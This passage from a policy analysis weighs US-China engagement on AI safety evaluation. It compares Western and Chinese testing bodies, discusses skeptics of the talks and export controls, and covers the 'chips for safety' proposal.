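The laboratory does best on published methods, since anyone can read its framework and use its DeepSight tools. But an American developer can run the tools itself, without giving anyone in Shanghai access to the model. So if the American center closed, the British institute would be a far more likely replacement, since it already works with American developers. Private evaluators could also do some of the work. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized generally agreed that independent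 evaluation is needed beyond the government institutes.

Chinese testers are more useful once an American model is on sale. Concordia AI's monitoring platform was still publishing risk scores for American models after the US government's testing center reportedly paused its public reports in June 2026. These scores come too late to affect a launch and depend largely on standard benchmarks, but they give foreign governments and customers some information they would otherwise lack.

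Chinese bodies could do most of the evaluation of Chinese models without Western help. They know the language, they can approach developers that keep their models closed, such as ByteDance, and the CAC could require companies to cooperate. Without Western evaluators, the main loss would be an outside check, because they can publicly name weak Chinese models and do not have to please a Chinese ministry. They can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they can test a closed Chinese model before its release only if the developer agrees.

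Open research is the easiest part of Western safety capacity for China to replace. Chinese groups publish dozens of papers a month, and they can study every part of an open-weight model, which outsiders cannot do with a closed American one. A method for detecting deception works the same wherever it comes from. But the most advanced models are American and closed, and some problems may appear in them first. If American companies and institutes stopped studying those models, or stopped publishing what they found, researchers in Beijing could not replace that work.

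### Is engagement worth it?

The basic argument for engagement is that borders offer little protection from a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment expected in May 2026 that Chinese models would soon match the abilities that made Anthropic's Mythos alarming, and pointed out that criminals can misuse a model wherever its developer is based. Testing only American models therefore cannot make the world safe. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the talks should build a common understanding of AI and leave negotiation for later. That aim is modest, but probably right after the confusion in Geneva.

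Skeptics think Beijing will use the talks for other purposes. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Past talks give some support to his doubts. The Chinese delegation in 2024 wanted to discuss export controls, and Kimmel writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances. But bad faith matters less for work that an American institute can check for itself, such as a published method or a test of an open-weight model.

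The pressure McGuire favors could also undermine the dialogue he wants. Tighter chip controls may make AI safer by slowing the development of dangerous Chinese models, but they also strengthen Chinese suspicion that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. Tsinghua CISS describes this problem as strategic mistrust that is growing even as both governments take AI risks more seriously. Washington may reasonably decide that the controls are worth the added mistrust, but it should then expect less from the talks.

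Another objection is that meetings make weak bodies look stronger than they are. A visit from a foreign institute lends CnAISDA prestige, and Beijing can cite it as proof that China takes safety seriously even if it requires nothing of Chinese developers. Foreign institutes can reduce this risk by working directly with the Chinese bodies that test models and by asking for something specific each time, such as full test results that name the models. If those bodies always refuse, the institutes will have learned something about them and lost little.

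The most ambitious idea is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Beijing clearly wants the chips, but it could keep them if it later broke its promises. The United States would also have trouble proving a breach, because nobody outside China can yet check what Chinese developers do before they release a model.
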